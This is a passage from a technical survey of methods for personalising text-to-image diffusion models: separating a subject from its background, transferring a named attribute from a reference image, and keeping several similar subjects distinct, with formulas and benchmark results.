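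DETEX scored 0.325 on CLIP-T and DreamBooth scored 0.311. On full images, DreamBooth had the higher DINO score, 0.664 against 0.650. When the researchers removed the backgrounds from the reference images before scoring, DETEX had the higher DINO score, 0.612 against 0.598.

DETEX should handle the owner's first set better than ConceptPrism, because its mask marks the sofa as background even when the sofa appears in every photograph. But the mask depends on a person's choice, since Cai and colleagues used a segmentation program to propose regions and then picked out the subject by hand. A mask around the terrier also includes its collar.

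The caption words beside the extra tokens also affect what those tokens learn. Cai and colleagues trained DETEX on a backpack with a smiling dog's face on it. With "view" in the caption, [V] captured the backpack correctly. With "pose", [P] absorbed some of the backpack's features, possibly because the method treated the printed face as an expression, and the texture of the generated backpacks changed. The method also had difficulty separating the subject from everything else when it had only one reference image, because there were no other images to show which features were specific to that one.

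### Why the frozen descriptions don't refute careful captions

One ConceptPrism test seems to be evidence against relying on captions. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a description of 8 to 32 words for each image, and the residual tokens normally start from this description and change during training. Freezing them at their starting values lowered CLIP-T from 0.357 to 0.313, the same score as DreamBooth with LoRA, and DINO from 0.210 to 0.197. ConceptPrism concludes that the improvement comes from training the tokens jointly, not from the quality of the descriptions.

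That conclusion holds for ConceptPrism, but these descriptions differ from careful training captions. The captioner had instructions to describe the whole scene, including the main subject, well enough for someone to reconstruct it. For the terrier, a description would mention the white ear as well as the sofa. In Kim, Park and Rhee's caption experiments, describing the subject made the generated images look less like it.

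The program also averages the vectors that the text encoder produces for each sentence in the descriptions. In an ordinary caption, "green" and "sofa" have separate vectors, and the model can use whichever is relevant at each position in the picture. Averaging mixes them with the vectors for the dog, the lighting and the camera angle. Training can make this mixture useful, but not if it is frozen.

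A fair test would compare ConceptPrism with the same LoRA trained on captions that describe everything except the subject, with each word kept separate. Kim and colleagues did not run this comparison. In the captioning experiments on the same base model, such captions improved text alignment.

### Pairs with and without the concept

ConceptPrism learns the target from what the images share. If a user can supply images with and without the target, training can learn it from the difference between them. *Lego* does this for concepts that cannot appear alone, such as "melted", and needs as few as four images. Two might show an ordinary Rubik's cube and two a melted one. All four captions include a new token for the cube, but only the captions for the melted cubes include the tokens for "melted". Since the cube's token has already learned the colours and squares from the ordinary images, the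 tokens for "melted" are less likely to encode them, and a melted teddy bear generated with those tokens should not have coloured squares.

A second loss term pulls each concept token towards synonyms of an ordinary word for the concept and away from that word's antonyms. The user supplies the word, so they still express part of their intention in language. In a user study, participants preferred *Lego*'s results to the baseline more than 70 per cent of the time.

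Jones, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair*, learn a style from a photograph and an artist's version of the same scene. They point out that a single artwork always mixes choices of style and content. Their method, Pair Customization, trains two LoRAs together. The content LoRA, $\Delta\theta_c$, learns to reconstruct the photograph. The model then reconstructs the artwork using both:

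$$\theta_{\text{combined}} = \theta_0 + \mathrm{sg}[\Delta\theta_c] + \Delta\theta_s$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the base model's weights, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that this step does not change the content LoRA. Only the style LoRA, $\Delta\theta_s$, can reduce the remaining error, so it learns the difference between the two pictures. To keep the two LoRAs separate, the researchers fix their input matrices $A$ in advance to respond to perpendicular directions, and train only the output matrices $B$.

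At generation time, the user discards the content LoRA. Jones and colleagues also keep the base model's own picture as the starting point and add the style as a correction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{base}} + \lambda_s\left[\epsilon_{\theta_s}(z_t, c_s) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c)\right]$$

The first term is the base model's usual prediction for the prompt $c$, and $c_s$ is the same prompt with the style's name added. At $\lambda_s = 0$, the result is the unstyled picture. In the paper's examples with Stable Diffusion XL, Pair Customization kept each dog's pose and identity, while a DreamBooth LoRA trained only on the artwork changed them.

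Training on a photograph paired with a drawing made from it helps the illustrator who has only drawn foxes. The content LoRA can learn the fox's real muzzle from the photograph, and the way she reshapes it becomes part of the style. A single pair still doesn't show whether she would reshape a horse's muzzle the same way.

The user also has to control what else changes within a pair. If the terrier sits in the photographs with its collar and stands in those without it, the difference between them also includes posture.

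### Holding the model near its starting point

Regularisation adds a penalty or limit to training, in this case to preserve what the base model has already learned. The oldest version in personalised fine-tuning is DreamBooth's prior preservation, which trains on two sets of images at once:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{prior}})$$

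$L_{\text{DM}}$ is the usual denoising loss, $D_{\text{ref}}$ contains the user's pictures, and $D_{\text{prior}}$ contains the base model's own pictures of ordinary dogs. The second term protects the existing meaning of "dog" but does not directly limit what [v] learns.

Lee and colleagues compared DreamBooth with and without the prior-preservation term on Stable Diffusion XL, plotting likeness to the subject against agreement with the prompt at several settings. Prior preservation improved agreement with the prompt but reduced likeness. Its results lay on roughly the same curve as those of ordinary DreamBooth, so it shifted the balance between the two measures without improving the trade-off.

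Their own method, Direct Consistency Optimization, needs no extra images. It compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on the reference images themselves:

$$L_{\text{DCO}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta_t\left(\lVert \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon\rVert_2^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\phi - \epsilon\rVert_2^2\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model's prediction and $\epsilon_\phi$ the base model's, both for the same noisy image and caption. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The inner bracket is the fine-tuned model's error minus the base model's, so it is negative once training has improved on the base model.

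The formula's gradient has the same direction as the gradient of the ordinary denoising loss, but is scaled by $1 - \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the improvement over the base model times $\beta_t$. At the start of training, $d$ is zero and the factor is 0.5. With $\beta_t = 1{,}000$, the value Lee and colleagues used, an improvement of 0.002 cuts the factor to 0.12, and one of 0.005 cuts it to less than 0.01. Training therefore slows once the model predicts a reference image somewhat better than the base model did.

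Lee and colleagues derive the loss from a standard reinforcement learning problem, in which a model is trained to maximise a reward but penalised for departing from the base model. Here the reward $f$ measures consistency with the reference images. The best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each result by $\exp(f/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging this equation expresses the reward in terms of the prediction errors of the fine-tuned and base models, so there is no need to train a separate reward model.

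Direct Consistency Optimization gave a better compromise than ordinary DreamBooth. It followed prompts about as well as prior preservation did and reproduced the subject more closely. The gain was largest when the researchers added together separately trained LoRAs for a subject and a style. Agreement with the prompt rose from 0.430 with ordinary DreamBooth LoRAs to 0.773, and likeness to the subject rose from 0.386 to 0.462, while likeness to the style fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.651. In tests with a single style image, the new loss also reduced the leakage of clothes and animals that detailed captions had not prevented.

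However, the loss is measured over the whole picture, so it falls whether the model gets better at predicting the white ear or the sofa. Naming the sofa in the captions should help, because the base model then predicts it better from the start and more of the improvement has to come from the dog.

### Coupling as excess dependence

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ACCORD*, define the problem statistically. A backpack and a girl who always appear together in the reference images become more closely linked in the model than backpacks and girls normally are. The researchers measure such links with a dependence coefficient. For two concepts $a$ and $b$, it is

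$$r(a, b) = \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The coefficient $r$ is 1 if the concepts are independent. If sofas appear in 5 per cent of all pictures and 10 per cent of pictures of dogs, $r$ for "dog" and "sofa" is 2. If a fine-tuned model puts a sofa in 80 per cent of its pictures of [v] dog, $r$ for "[v] dog" and "sofa" is 16. The aim is to reduce $r$ from 16 to 2, so that [v] keeps the ordinary association between dogs and sofas and loses only the excess.

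In the full definition, the coefficient for the personalised subject depends on the generated image $x_0$. With $c_p$ for the personalised subject, $c_s$ for its class and $c_g$ for another concept in the caption, Liu and colleagues define coupling as the average size of $\log r(c_p, c_g \mid x_0) - \log r(c_s, c_g)$. They divide this difference into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\log r(c_p, c_g \mid x_0) - \log r(c_p, c_g)}_{\text{arises during denoising}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log r(c_p, c_g) - \log r(c_s, c_g)}_{\text{already in the learned token}}$$

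The middle terms cancel. They represent the dependence at the start of generation, when the image is pure noise and contains no information about either concept.

A loss term for each part reduces it. The denoising term limits how much the dependence changes from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues show that they can calculate this change from four predictions for the same noisy image: with both concepts in the text, with each alone, and with neither. If $U$ is the predicted image after the step and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, the change is

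$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\left[\lVert U_{pg} - U_p\rVert^2 + \lVert U_{pg} - U_g\rVert^2 - \lVert U_{pg} - U_\varnothing\rVert^2\right]$$

This is zero if, for example, "[v] dog" and "sofa" change the prediction in perpendicular directions and their combined effect is the sum of the two, but not if "[v] dog" already produces the whole effect of "sofa".

The term for the learned token applies only when training changes the token's own vector. It uses CLIP embeddings $f$:

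$$L_{\text{PD}} = \mathbb{E}_{c_g}\left[\,\lvert \cos(f_p, f_g) - \cos(f_s, f_g)\rvert\,\right]$$

The new token should be about as similar to "sofa" as the word "dog" is. Cosine similarity is only an indirect measure of how often concepts occur together, so this term follows the definition less closely than the denoising term does.

Users can add these losses to existing methods. On DreamBench, the results with one fixed setting were:

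| Method | CLIP-T without ACCORD | CLIP-T with | DINO without | DINO with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.303 | 0.311 | 0.693 | 0.735 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.342 | 0.339 | 0.569 | 0.652 |
| LoRA on Stable Diffusion XL | 0.345 | 0.351 | 0.721 | 0.719 |

Liu and colleagues isolated the subject in both real and generated images before computing DINO scores, so copied backgrounds cannot explain the gains. The improvement is large for DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion but small for LoRA, the method most people use. Human judges still preferred ACCORD to plain LoRA in 70.5 per cent of comparisons and chose plain LoRA in 17.6 per cent. The researchers adjusted the loss weights for each subject, which an ordinary user may not do. The extra predictions also raise DreamBooth's memory use from 26.5 to 45.3 gigabytes.

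ACCORD can separate [v] only from concepts that the training captions mention. Liu and colleagues show a model that could not draw sunglasses in the shape of a cube because no training prompt had mentioned shape. The owner therefore still has to name the sofa in the captions, or use a captioner that does. The method also fails if the base model cannot combine the class with the other concept.

### What happens to features nobody specifies

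Each of these methods has a default for features that the user has not specified. For the owner's first four photographs, all with the green sofa, the defaults would probably have these effects:

| Method | What determines where the sofa goes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrism | whether every photograph shows it | [v] stores it |
| DETEX | the mask around the dog | the background token stores it |
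| Prior preservation | no rule for [v] | [v] stores it |
| Direct Consistency Optimization | how well the base model predicts it from the caption | [v] stores less of it if the caption names it |
| ACCORD | the usual link between dogs and sofas | [v] loses the excess link if the caption names it |

DETEX does well here only because the unwanted feature lies outside the mask. It would not have this advantage with a collar that the dog wears in every photograph.

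A default can also remove something the user wants. Suppose the terrier has three legs and the captions mention it. Few dogs have three legs, so ACCORD would count the strong link between [v] and "three legs" as excess and weaken it. The owner would want the model to keep that link, since having three legs is part of how her dog looks. But the link has the same statistics as one between [v] and an unwanted sofa that dogs rarely lie on.

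A better loss cannot remove this limitation while the inputs to training stay the same. Those inputs are the images, the text, any masks, the base model and some random numbers. Suppose the owner's brother uploads the same four photographs and also types only "dog", but wants to make a series of greeting cards about the terrier and its sofa. With the same settings and random numbers, both would receive exactly the same model, so a model that leaves out the sofa for her would also leave it out for him, even though he wants it.

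## Telling the model which attribute to take from a reference image

The owner and her brother would receive the same model because they gave the program the same inputs. If each also named the attribute to take from the photographs, the inputs would differ, and so could the results. Some methods accept this kind of instruction. The user supplies a reference image and a few words naming one attribute, such as material, lighting or pose.

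Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *U-VAP*, illustrate the task with a photograph of a rabbit statue, from which a user may want either the material or the colour. Suppose the statue is glossy red ceramic and the user asks for a backpack. The correct picture depends on the attribute named:

| Attribute named | Correct result | Features to leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Material | a backpack of glossy ceramic, in any colour | red, rabbit shape |
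| Colour | a red backpack of ordinary cloth | ceramic, gloss, rabbit shape |
| Shape | a rabbit-shaped backpack, in any cloth and colour | red, ceramic, gloss |

A mask is no help here, because the red, the gloss and the curve of the ears all occupy the same pixels.

### Generating the missing counterexamples

A user who wanted only the colour of a red statue could photograph a bag, a door and a car in exactly that shade, but few people have all three. U-VAP generates the pictures instead. It first runs 500 steps of ordinary DreamBooth training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that the trigger token stands for the whole statue. The user then names the target attribute, and GPT-3.5 Turbo writes two sets of prompts. If the target is colour, the target prompts keep the statue's colour and change the object, while the non-target prompts keep the statue and change its colour.

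The fine-tuned model generates about 200 candidate images from these prompts. Many are poor because the model has not yet learned to separate the attributes. A program keeps the 10 per cent that CLIP rates as most similar to the original photograph, and a person picks two to six of those for training.

The method then trains two new tokens together for another 1,000 steps, [tgt] on the target images and [ngt] on the non-target images, with the usual denoising loss for each set. Ideally, the target images have only the colour in common, so each one is a counterexample image for the statue's shape. The new objects do not have to look right. In a test with a colourful cat statue, the model failed to draw a proper broom, but [tgt] could still learn the colours from that picture.

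The two tokens usually overlap a little, so U-VAP corrects the target vector at generation time by moving it away from the non-target one:

$$v = v_{\text{tgt}} + \lambda\,(v_{\text{tgt}} - v_{\text{ngt}}), \qquad \lambda = 0.3$$

For example, $v_{\text{tgt}}$ might contain all of the colour and 0.2 of the shape, and $v_{\text{ngt}}$ all of the shape and 0.2 of the colour. The corrected vector contains 1.24 of the colour and −0.04 of the shape, so the shape has almost gone and the colour is slightly exaggerated. In a test where structure was the target, pictures made without the correction had unwanted stripes and distorted faces. Correction strengths of 0.3 and above largely removed the unwanted features.

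Wu and colleagues asked 55 volunteers to compare U-VAP with three other methods on 24 sets of images. About two thirds of the votes named U-VAP's image the most accurate, and DreamBooth came second with 15 per cent. The automatic scores are harder to interpret. When colour was the target, DreamBooth had a higher CLIP-T score than U-VAP, 0.303 against 0.292, because it often drew the new object well but lost the reference colour, and losing the colour barely affects CLIP-T.

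The automatic filter is a weak point because a picture can resemble the original photograph either because it has the right colour or because it still has the rabbit's ears. Wu and colleagues strongly recommend having a person choose the pictures, which in effect specifies the target a second time.

The method also depends on the first round of training. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a birdhouse in the cat statue's colours kept part of the cat's tail, while Stable Diffusion XL separated colour from structure better. Words in the prompt can also interfere. After the model had learned the structure of a bird statue, the word "bird" in a prompt suppressed that structure and produced an ordinary bird.

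### One encoder for any named attribute

U-VAP repeats its generation, selection and second round of training for every new attribute. *Omni-Attribute* (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single encoder in advance for all users. The encoder takes an image and a text such as "material" and outputs a sequence of vectors that should describe only the material. A generator combines these vectors with an ordinary prompt, so the user doesn't have to train anything.

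The encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. The generator is FLUX.1-dev, whose own weights stay frozen. Small added layers feed the vectors into the generator's attention mechanism.

Each training example is a pair of images with two lists of attributes. Positive attributes are the same in both images, and negative attributes differ. If one photograph shows the ceramic rabbit in a garden and another shows it in a studio, "colour" and "material" are positive, while "background" and "lighting" are negative. The researchers sampled 23.7 million pairs from themed image collections, in which the pictures typically come from a single photo session. A large vision-language model labelled 200,000 pairs, and a smaller one trained on those labels labelled the rest. The labels contain about 600,000 different attribute names.

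Training has two objectives. For the generative loss, the encoder receives one image of the pair, $I_r$, with all the positive attributes, and the generator has to reproduce the other image, $I_g$:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = \phi\big(D(E(I_r, \{a_1^+, \dots, a_m^+\}),\, c_g),\; I_g\big)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $D$ is the generator, $c_g$ is the caption of $I_g$, and $\phi$ measures the difference between two images. If the encoder carries over the garden from the first photograph, the loss rises, because the second photograph shows a studio.

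The contrastive loss makes the vectors depend on the attribute's name. Let $s(a, b)$ be the similarity between the vectors for attribute $a$ in one image and attribute $b$ in the other, calculated as the exponential of their cosine similarity divided by a constant. For one positive and one negative attribute,

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{s(a^+, a^+)}{s(a^+, a^+) + s(a^+, a^-) + s(a^-, a^+) + s(a^-, a^-)}$$

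An encoder that ignored the name would produce the same vector for "colour" and "background". All four terms would then be equal, and the loss would be $\log 4$, or about 1.39. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to give the two photographs similar vectors for colour and make every other pairing dissimilar.

A user can also combine attributes from several reference images, such as the material of the rabbit and the lighting of another picture. For each reference image, the method takes the difference between the generator's prediction with the attribute vectors and its prediction without any input, then adds these differences to the prediction for the prompt. The evidence for this is a set of example images.

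### Copy-and-paste artefacts

Chen and colleagues say a generated picture has "copy-and-paste" artefacts when it contains parts of the reference that nobody asked for. They trace the problem to general-purpose encoders such as CLIP, which compress a whole image into one representation. If a user wants only a person's identity, the generator still receives information about the lighting and clothes, with nothing to mark it as irrelevant.

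Incomplete labels can cause the same fault. When the researchers left any shared attribute out of the text during training, the encoder began to encode the entire image. The generative loss makes this likely. If both photographs show red ceramic but the text names only the material, the generator still has to draw the red, and the easiest solution is for the vectors labelled "material" to include the colour. A vague training caption has much the same effect on a trigger token.

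The contrastive loss changed the vectors far more than the pictures. Without it, the vectors for shared and differing attributes were almost equally similar across a pair, with a gap in similarity of −0.002. With it, the gap was 0.608. But the score for following the prompt rose only from 0.873 to 0.896, and the score for reproducing the attribute fell slightly, from 0.651 to 0.641. A setting that separated the vectors more, with a gap of 0.738, cut the attribute score to 0.513. Vectors that are easy to tell apart may carry too little detail for the model to reproduce the attribute.

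For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues chose 15 attributes, with five reference images and five prompts for each. Five attributes concerned concrete things, such as clothing and the identity of an object. The other ten were more abstract, including pose, material, lighting and artistic style. The researchers gave image-editing models the instruction to preserve the named attribute and generate the prompt. Ten people rated the results, and the table shows their scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

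| Method | Concrete: prompt | Concrete: attribute | Abstract: prompt | Abstract: attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | 0.930 | 0.605 | 0.916 | 0.433 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.905 | 0.879 | 0.932 | 0.469 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.706 | 0.891 | 0.613 | 0.862 |
| Omni-Attribute | 0.956 | 0.769 | 0.937 | 0.703 |

Qwen-Image-Edit has the best attribute scores and the worst prompt scores, as one would expect from a model that copies too much of the reference image. A near-copy of the rabbit photograph preserves the material, but it also preserves everything else in the photograph and so matches the prompt poorly.

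Omni-Attribute's advantage is on abstract attributes. On concrete ones, its average score, including naturalness, was 0.865, against 0.862 for FLUX.1 Kontext, which reproduced the attribute more closely. GPT-4o scored the same images and gave Omni-Attribute 0.518 for reproducing abstract attributes, while human raters gave it 0.703.

Some attributes remained entangled. When the target was Vincent van Gogh's identity, the generated pictures mostly kept his hairstyle too. This is probably because people rarely change their hair during a photo session, so most training pairs that share an identity also share a hairstyle. The researchers had a separate set of 8,770 pairs for hairstyle and suggest using it more often in training. But they doubt that the two attributes can ever be fully separated, because hairstyle may be part of identity. The terrier's owner could ask the same about the dog's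 summer haircut.

*UniVerse* (2026) also extracts pose and material from reference images without masks. The paper shows examples of this and reports that earlier methods still often transfer the wrong concept.

### A photographic style in eight parts

People can often recognise a photographer's style without being able to name what produces it. A slightly dark picture with warm highlights could result from low exposure, deep shadows, a tint or all three. Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Image Filter*, divide photographic style into eight concepts: sharpness, vignetting (darker or lighter corners), saturation, tint, exposure, contrast, highlights and shadows. Each has a formula. For an image $I$ with average brightness $\bar I$ and an adjustment strength $\xi$ between −1 and 1, exposure and contrast are

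$$f_{\text{exposure}}(I) = (1+\xi)\,I, \qquad f_{\text{contrast}}(I) = \bar I + (1+\xi)(I - \bar I)$$

The researchers used the formulas to make training pairs. They changed the eight settings at random in ordinary photographs, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn one version into another according to a text that named the desired settings. This teaches the model what each word does and what an average photograph looks like. To protect a picture's content, the method subtracts the prediction made without the style text from the prediction made with it, and adds only the difference to the original.

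A user then supplies one to five reference photographs. The model's weights stay fixed, and Textual Inversion learns one new word for each concept, such as "[v4] tint". At each training step, the program includes a random subset of the eight words and sets the other concepts to average. The loss gives more weight to the parts of the picture that the selected concepts affect most. Training takes about an hour per set of photographs. When the researchers learned the whole style as a single word, the results had dark blue spots and contrast that the references lacked.

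Three photographers' sets came with unedited originals, so Zhu and colleagues could compare the filtered pictures with the photographers' own edits. They measured the match by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the pixels are closer. Personalized Image Filter scored 28.79 and FLUX.1 Kontext scored 22.65, hardly better than the 22.48 for leaving the photograph unedited. The two methods were much closer in a study where 30 amateurs and 15 professional photographers gave them average ratings of 4.53 and 4.30 out of 5, respectively.

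Kontext worked from the photographers' written descriptions and the filter worked from their pictures, so the comparison mainly shows what the descriptions left out. For example, a description can mention a saturated blue without specifying how saturated it is. Three sets are too few to estimate how large the difference is in general.

References that disagree on an attribute can cancel it out. Zhu and colleagues combined a blue-tinted picture with an orange-tinted one in an otherwise similar style. The orange picture served as a counterexample image for the blue, leaving the word for tint close to average, while the shared low contrast remained. However, the method cannot learn anything outside its list of words. If the owner wanted the style of her flash photograph from the kitchen, the method could learn the green tint but not the film grain, because the list has no word for it.

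*RefRetouch* (2026) removes the hour of training. It converts each of a user's before-and-after examples into a style code, finds the examples most relevant to the new photograph, and applies a weighted average of their codes. Both pictures in a pair show the same scene, so the difference between them is the retouching.

### Reference images in the models of late 2026

Most people now choose attributes by writing a prompt for a general image model. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced the company's current model on 4 November, reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its products.

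OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to number their reference images and give each a purpose, such as subject, style, clothing or background. For edits, it recommends stating what should change and listing what must stay the same. A user with the ceramic rabbit could write: "Image 1 is a material reference only. Draw a backpack in the same glossy ceramic, but make it blue and do not copy the rabbit's shape." A careful training caption expresses the same decisions, but here the user makes them when asking for a picture.

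Other companies build some of the choices into the product. Google's image model documentation, *Nano Banana image generation*, groups up to 14 reference images by type. Nano Banana 2.1 accepts up to ten pictures of objects and four of characters. Only the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro Image has a style category, which accepts up to three pictures. Material, pose and lighting have no category, so the prompt has to name them. Ideogram has separate tools called Colorways and Material Swap. In Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Image Klein, a user can draw a box to confine an edit to one area. The box can separate the terrier from the sofa, but not a statue's colour from its material.

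*Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), by the entertainment company Character.ai, describes models that take the style from one image, the identity from another, and the action and setting from the prompt. The company trained them from the open model Qwen-Image because general models did not reliably get identity, style and composition right in one pass. All users share the same models, so the training happens once and each user only supplies references. The page compares the models' images with those from other models but gives no scores.

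There is little independent evidence on how well the newest models select attributes. Black Forest Labs cites third-party rankings that place FLUX 3.1 Image above Nano Banana 2.1, but these are Elo ratings, which combine many comparisons between pictures into one number. A model could rank highly and still copy a reference object's red colour when asked for its ceramic material. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues tests for this, but the editing models it covers date from 2025.

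Per-user fine-tuning is now unnecessary for many everyday requests. An owner who wants a few pictures of her terrier on a beach can attach her four photographs and write that the sofa should not appear. She needs no trigger token, training captions or prior preservation. Mistakes are also easier to fix. If the sofa returns, she can change the instruction, whereas a fine-tuned model that has stored the sofa in [v] may need retraining. Her brother can use the same photographs with a different instruction.

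This approach has limits. These models accept only 10 to 14 reference images, too few for the 27 illustrations in Black Forest Labs' style example. The user also has to repeat the instruction for every picture, and OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, written for the previous version, warns that repeated edits can change details the user meant to preserve. The newer guide still recommends pasting the edit into the original if part of a picture must stay the same pixel for pixel.

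With some models, references are the only option. According to Scenario's help page *GPT Image 2*, users cannot fine-tune this earlier OpenAI model or train a LoRA for it, but they can guide it with up to ten references. Black Forest Labs and Ideogram still offer custom models, which suggests that businesses still want them. However, both companies profit from the service, so the offer is weak evidence that references are insufficient.

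### What "like this picture" leaves open

The prompt "Make a backpack like this picture" doesn't specify which attributes to copy. As with the trigger token, any combination of the picture's features fits the request, and which combination the user gets depends on the model's training.

Naming the attribute narrows what the model should copy but can still leave it ambiguous. When Wu and colleagues asked for the colour of a cat statue with coloured stripes, they counted a hat with the same stripes as a success. Another user might have wanted the same colours without the stripes. "Style" is even broader. One of OpenAI's examples combines a pixel-art picture with the instruction "Use the same style from the input image" and a request for a motorcyclist on a white background. If the prompt didn't specify the background, it would be unclear whether the reference's background was part of its style.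 The guide therefore suggests giving a style reference a narrower role, such as supplying the palette, texture or medium.

An attribute may also have no obvious place on the new object. If the red rabbit has a white belly, its colours do not determine which part of a backpack should be white. The user may have no preference until they see a picture with the white somewhere unexpected.

A second reference image can show what the user finds hard to put into words. Adding a blue ceramic cup to the red ceramic rabbit suggests that the user wants the material rather than the colour. But current models also accept several references to combine them, so the same two pictures could produce a backpack with a rabbit on the front and a cup in the side pocket. The user has to explain that only the shared feature counts, or the program has to ask.

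## When similar concepts appear in the same images

The terrier's owner adopts its sister. Both dogs are brown, but the first has a white ear and the sister has a white paw. The owner wants two trigger tokens, [v1] and [v2], so she can ask for either dog or both. If every photograph shows the dogs side by side and has the caption "a photo of [v1] dog and [v2] dog", the model may draw one dog with both marks or two dogs with white ears.

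*CopyCat* (2026) describes this kind of identity confusion as a common failure when generators draw several personalised subjects, particularly ones that look alike. It can also occur without fine-tuning. In an example from *AI-T2I* (2026), plain Stable Diffusion could not keep the dogs distinct when the prompt was "A cat and two dogs".

### Close words and shared pixels

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-confusing Generation of Customized Concepts in Diffusion Models*, traced part of the problem to how close the words' vectors are. They prompted Stable Diffusion for pairs such as "a cat and a dog" and used an object detector to estimate whether both were present. Pairs with distant vectors, such as "octopus" and "cat", rarely blended, while pairs with close vectors often did. New tokens are a hard case because training usually starts each one as a copy of its class noun, so two tokens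 for different dogs, [v1] and [v2], would start with identical vectors.

The other route runs through attention maps, which show how much weight a token receives at each position in the picture. Let $q$ be the query at a position on the first dog, and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the keys of the two trigger tokens. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \exp\left(\frac{q^{\top}(k_1 - k_2)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

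If the exponent is 3, [v1] gets about 95 per cent of the two tokens' combined weight. If it is 0.2, [v1] gets only 55 per cent, and the layer mixes the two dogs' features almost equally. The keys are computed directly from the token vectors, so vectors that are close together also produce overlapping maps.

Even well-separated tokens can fail if the dogs' pixels produce similar queries. Su, He and colleagues (2025) plotted the queries for similar-looking objects in *MIFO* and found them heavily intermixed. Features can also spread without any word through self-attention, in which each position in the picture draws on others that resemble it. *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) measured an average response of 0.1168 from other subjects and 0.1037 from the background in pictures of two subjects, and 0.1360 and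 0.1001 in pictures of three.

The denoising loss does little to correct this. Both tokens appear in every caption and only word order distinguishes them, so exchanging what they store barely changes the loss.

### Moving the words apart

Lin and colleagues' method, CLIF, separates the tokens before it trains the image generator. It first turns a few pictures of each character into a large set of captioned examples:

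- The program cuts each character out of its background and places it beside an ordinary subject, such as a police officer or a dog. The caption says which is on the left and which on the right.
- GPT-4 lists the character's parts, such as hair, hat and necklace, and the program makes similar examples from cut-outs of those parts.
- A third set places two of the learned characters side by side.

The first two sets train the text encoder $\tau$ with a contrastive loss. For a caption $p$ and its picture $q$, the loss is

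$$L_{\text{CLIF}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(\tau(p), f(q))\big)}{\sum_{q^-}\exp\big(s(\tau(p), f(q^-))\big)}$$

where $f$ is CLIP's image encoder, $s$ measures similarity, and $q^-$ runs over the pictures in the batch that do not match the caption. Lowering the loss moves a character's vector towards its own pictures and away from everyone else's. The denoising loss never makes that comparison.

CLIF then freezes the text encoder and trains one LoRA for all the characters, using the side-by-side pictures. This stage addresses a different fault, in which one subject replaces the other. For example, Stable Diffusion tends to draw two pugs when the prompt is for a cat and a pug.

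Lin and colleagues tested 18 characters from lesser-known films, nine of them real people and nine animated. Both scores below are CLIP similarities:

| Method | Text, one character | Text, several | Image, one character | Image, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.604 | 0.507 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| DreamBooth | 0.617 | 0.523 | 0.754 | 0.711 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.622 | 0.511 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
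| Custom Diffusion with CLIF | 0.657 | 0.535 | 0.774 | 0.730 |
| CLIF | 0.630 | 0.599 | 0.787 | 0.761 |

Every method was less accurate when it had to draw several characters in one image, but CLIF's prompt-following declined the least. Leaving out the whole-character examples lowered CLIF's image score on these multi-character images from 0.761 to 0.729, while leaving out the body parts lowered it only to 0.753.

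The characters were mostly human but did not look much alike. For the two terriers, the contrast would depend on an ear and a paw, and CLIP's image encoder may register such small differences only weakly.

### Giving each word its own region

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Calibration for Disentangled Text-to-Image Personalization*, work on the attention maps instead. Their method, DisenDiff, learns two concepts from a single picture with a caption such as "[v1] cat and [v2] dog". In ordinary training, they found, the maps of the new tokens were scattered, while those of "cat" and "dog" roughly followed the animals. They therefore used the class nouns as anchors and added two losses:

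$$L_{\text{bind}} = 1 - \frac{A_{v_i} \cap A_{c_i}}{A_{v_i} \cup A_{c_i}}, \qquad L_{\text{separate}} = \frac{A_{c_1} \cap A_{c_2}}{A_{c_1} \cup A_{c_2}}$$

Here $A_{v_i}$ is the map of a trigger token and $A_{c_i}$ is the map of its class noun. The binding loss moves each trigger's map onto its noun's map, and the separation loss reduces the overlap between the two nouns' maps. The separation loss divides this overlap by the maps' combined area because a loss on the overlap alone shrank the maps until they missed much of each animal.

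DisenDiff also blurs the maps so that a trigger covers the whole animal, and it squares the values for the class nouns. Squaring reduces a weight of 0.9 only to 0.81 but reduces a weight of 0.3 to 0.09, which removes most of the faint spillover onto the other animal.

On ten pictures with 30 prompts each, DisenDiff averaged 0.775 for likeness to the reference, compared with 0.762 for Custom Diffusion and 0.696 for DreamBooth. DisenDiff and Custom Diffusion both scored 0.780 for following the prompt. The gain in likeness was larger for a picture of a man and a woman, where the score rose from 0.719 to 0.749.

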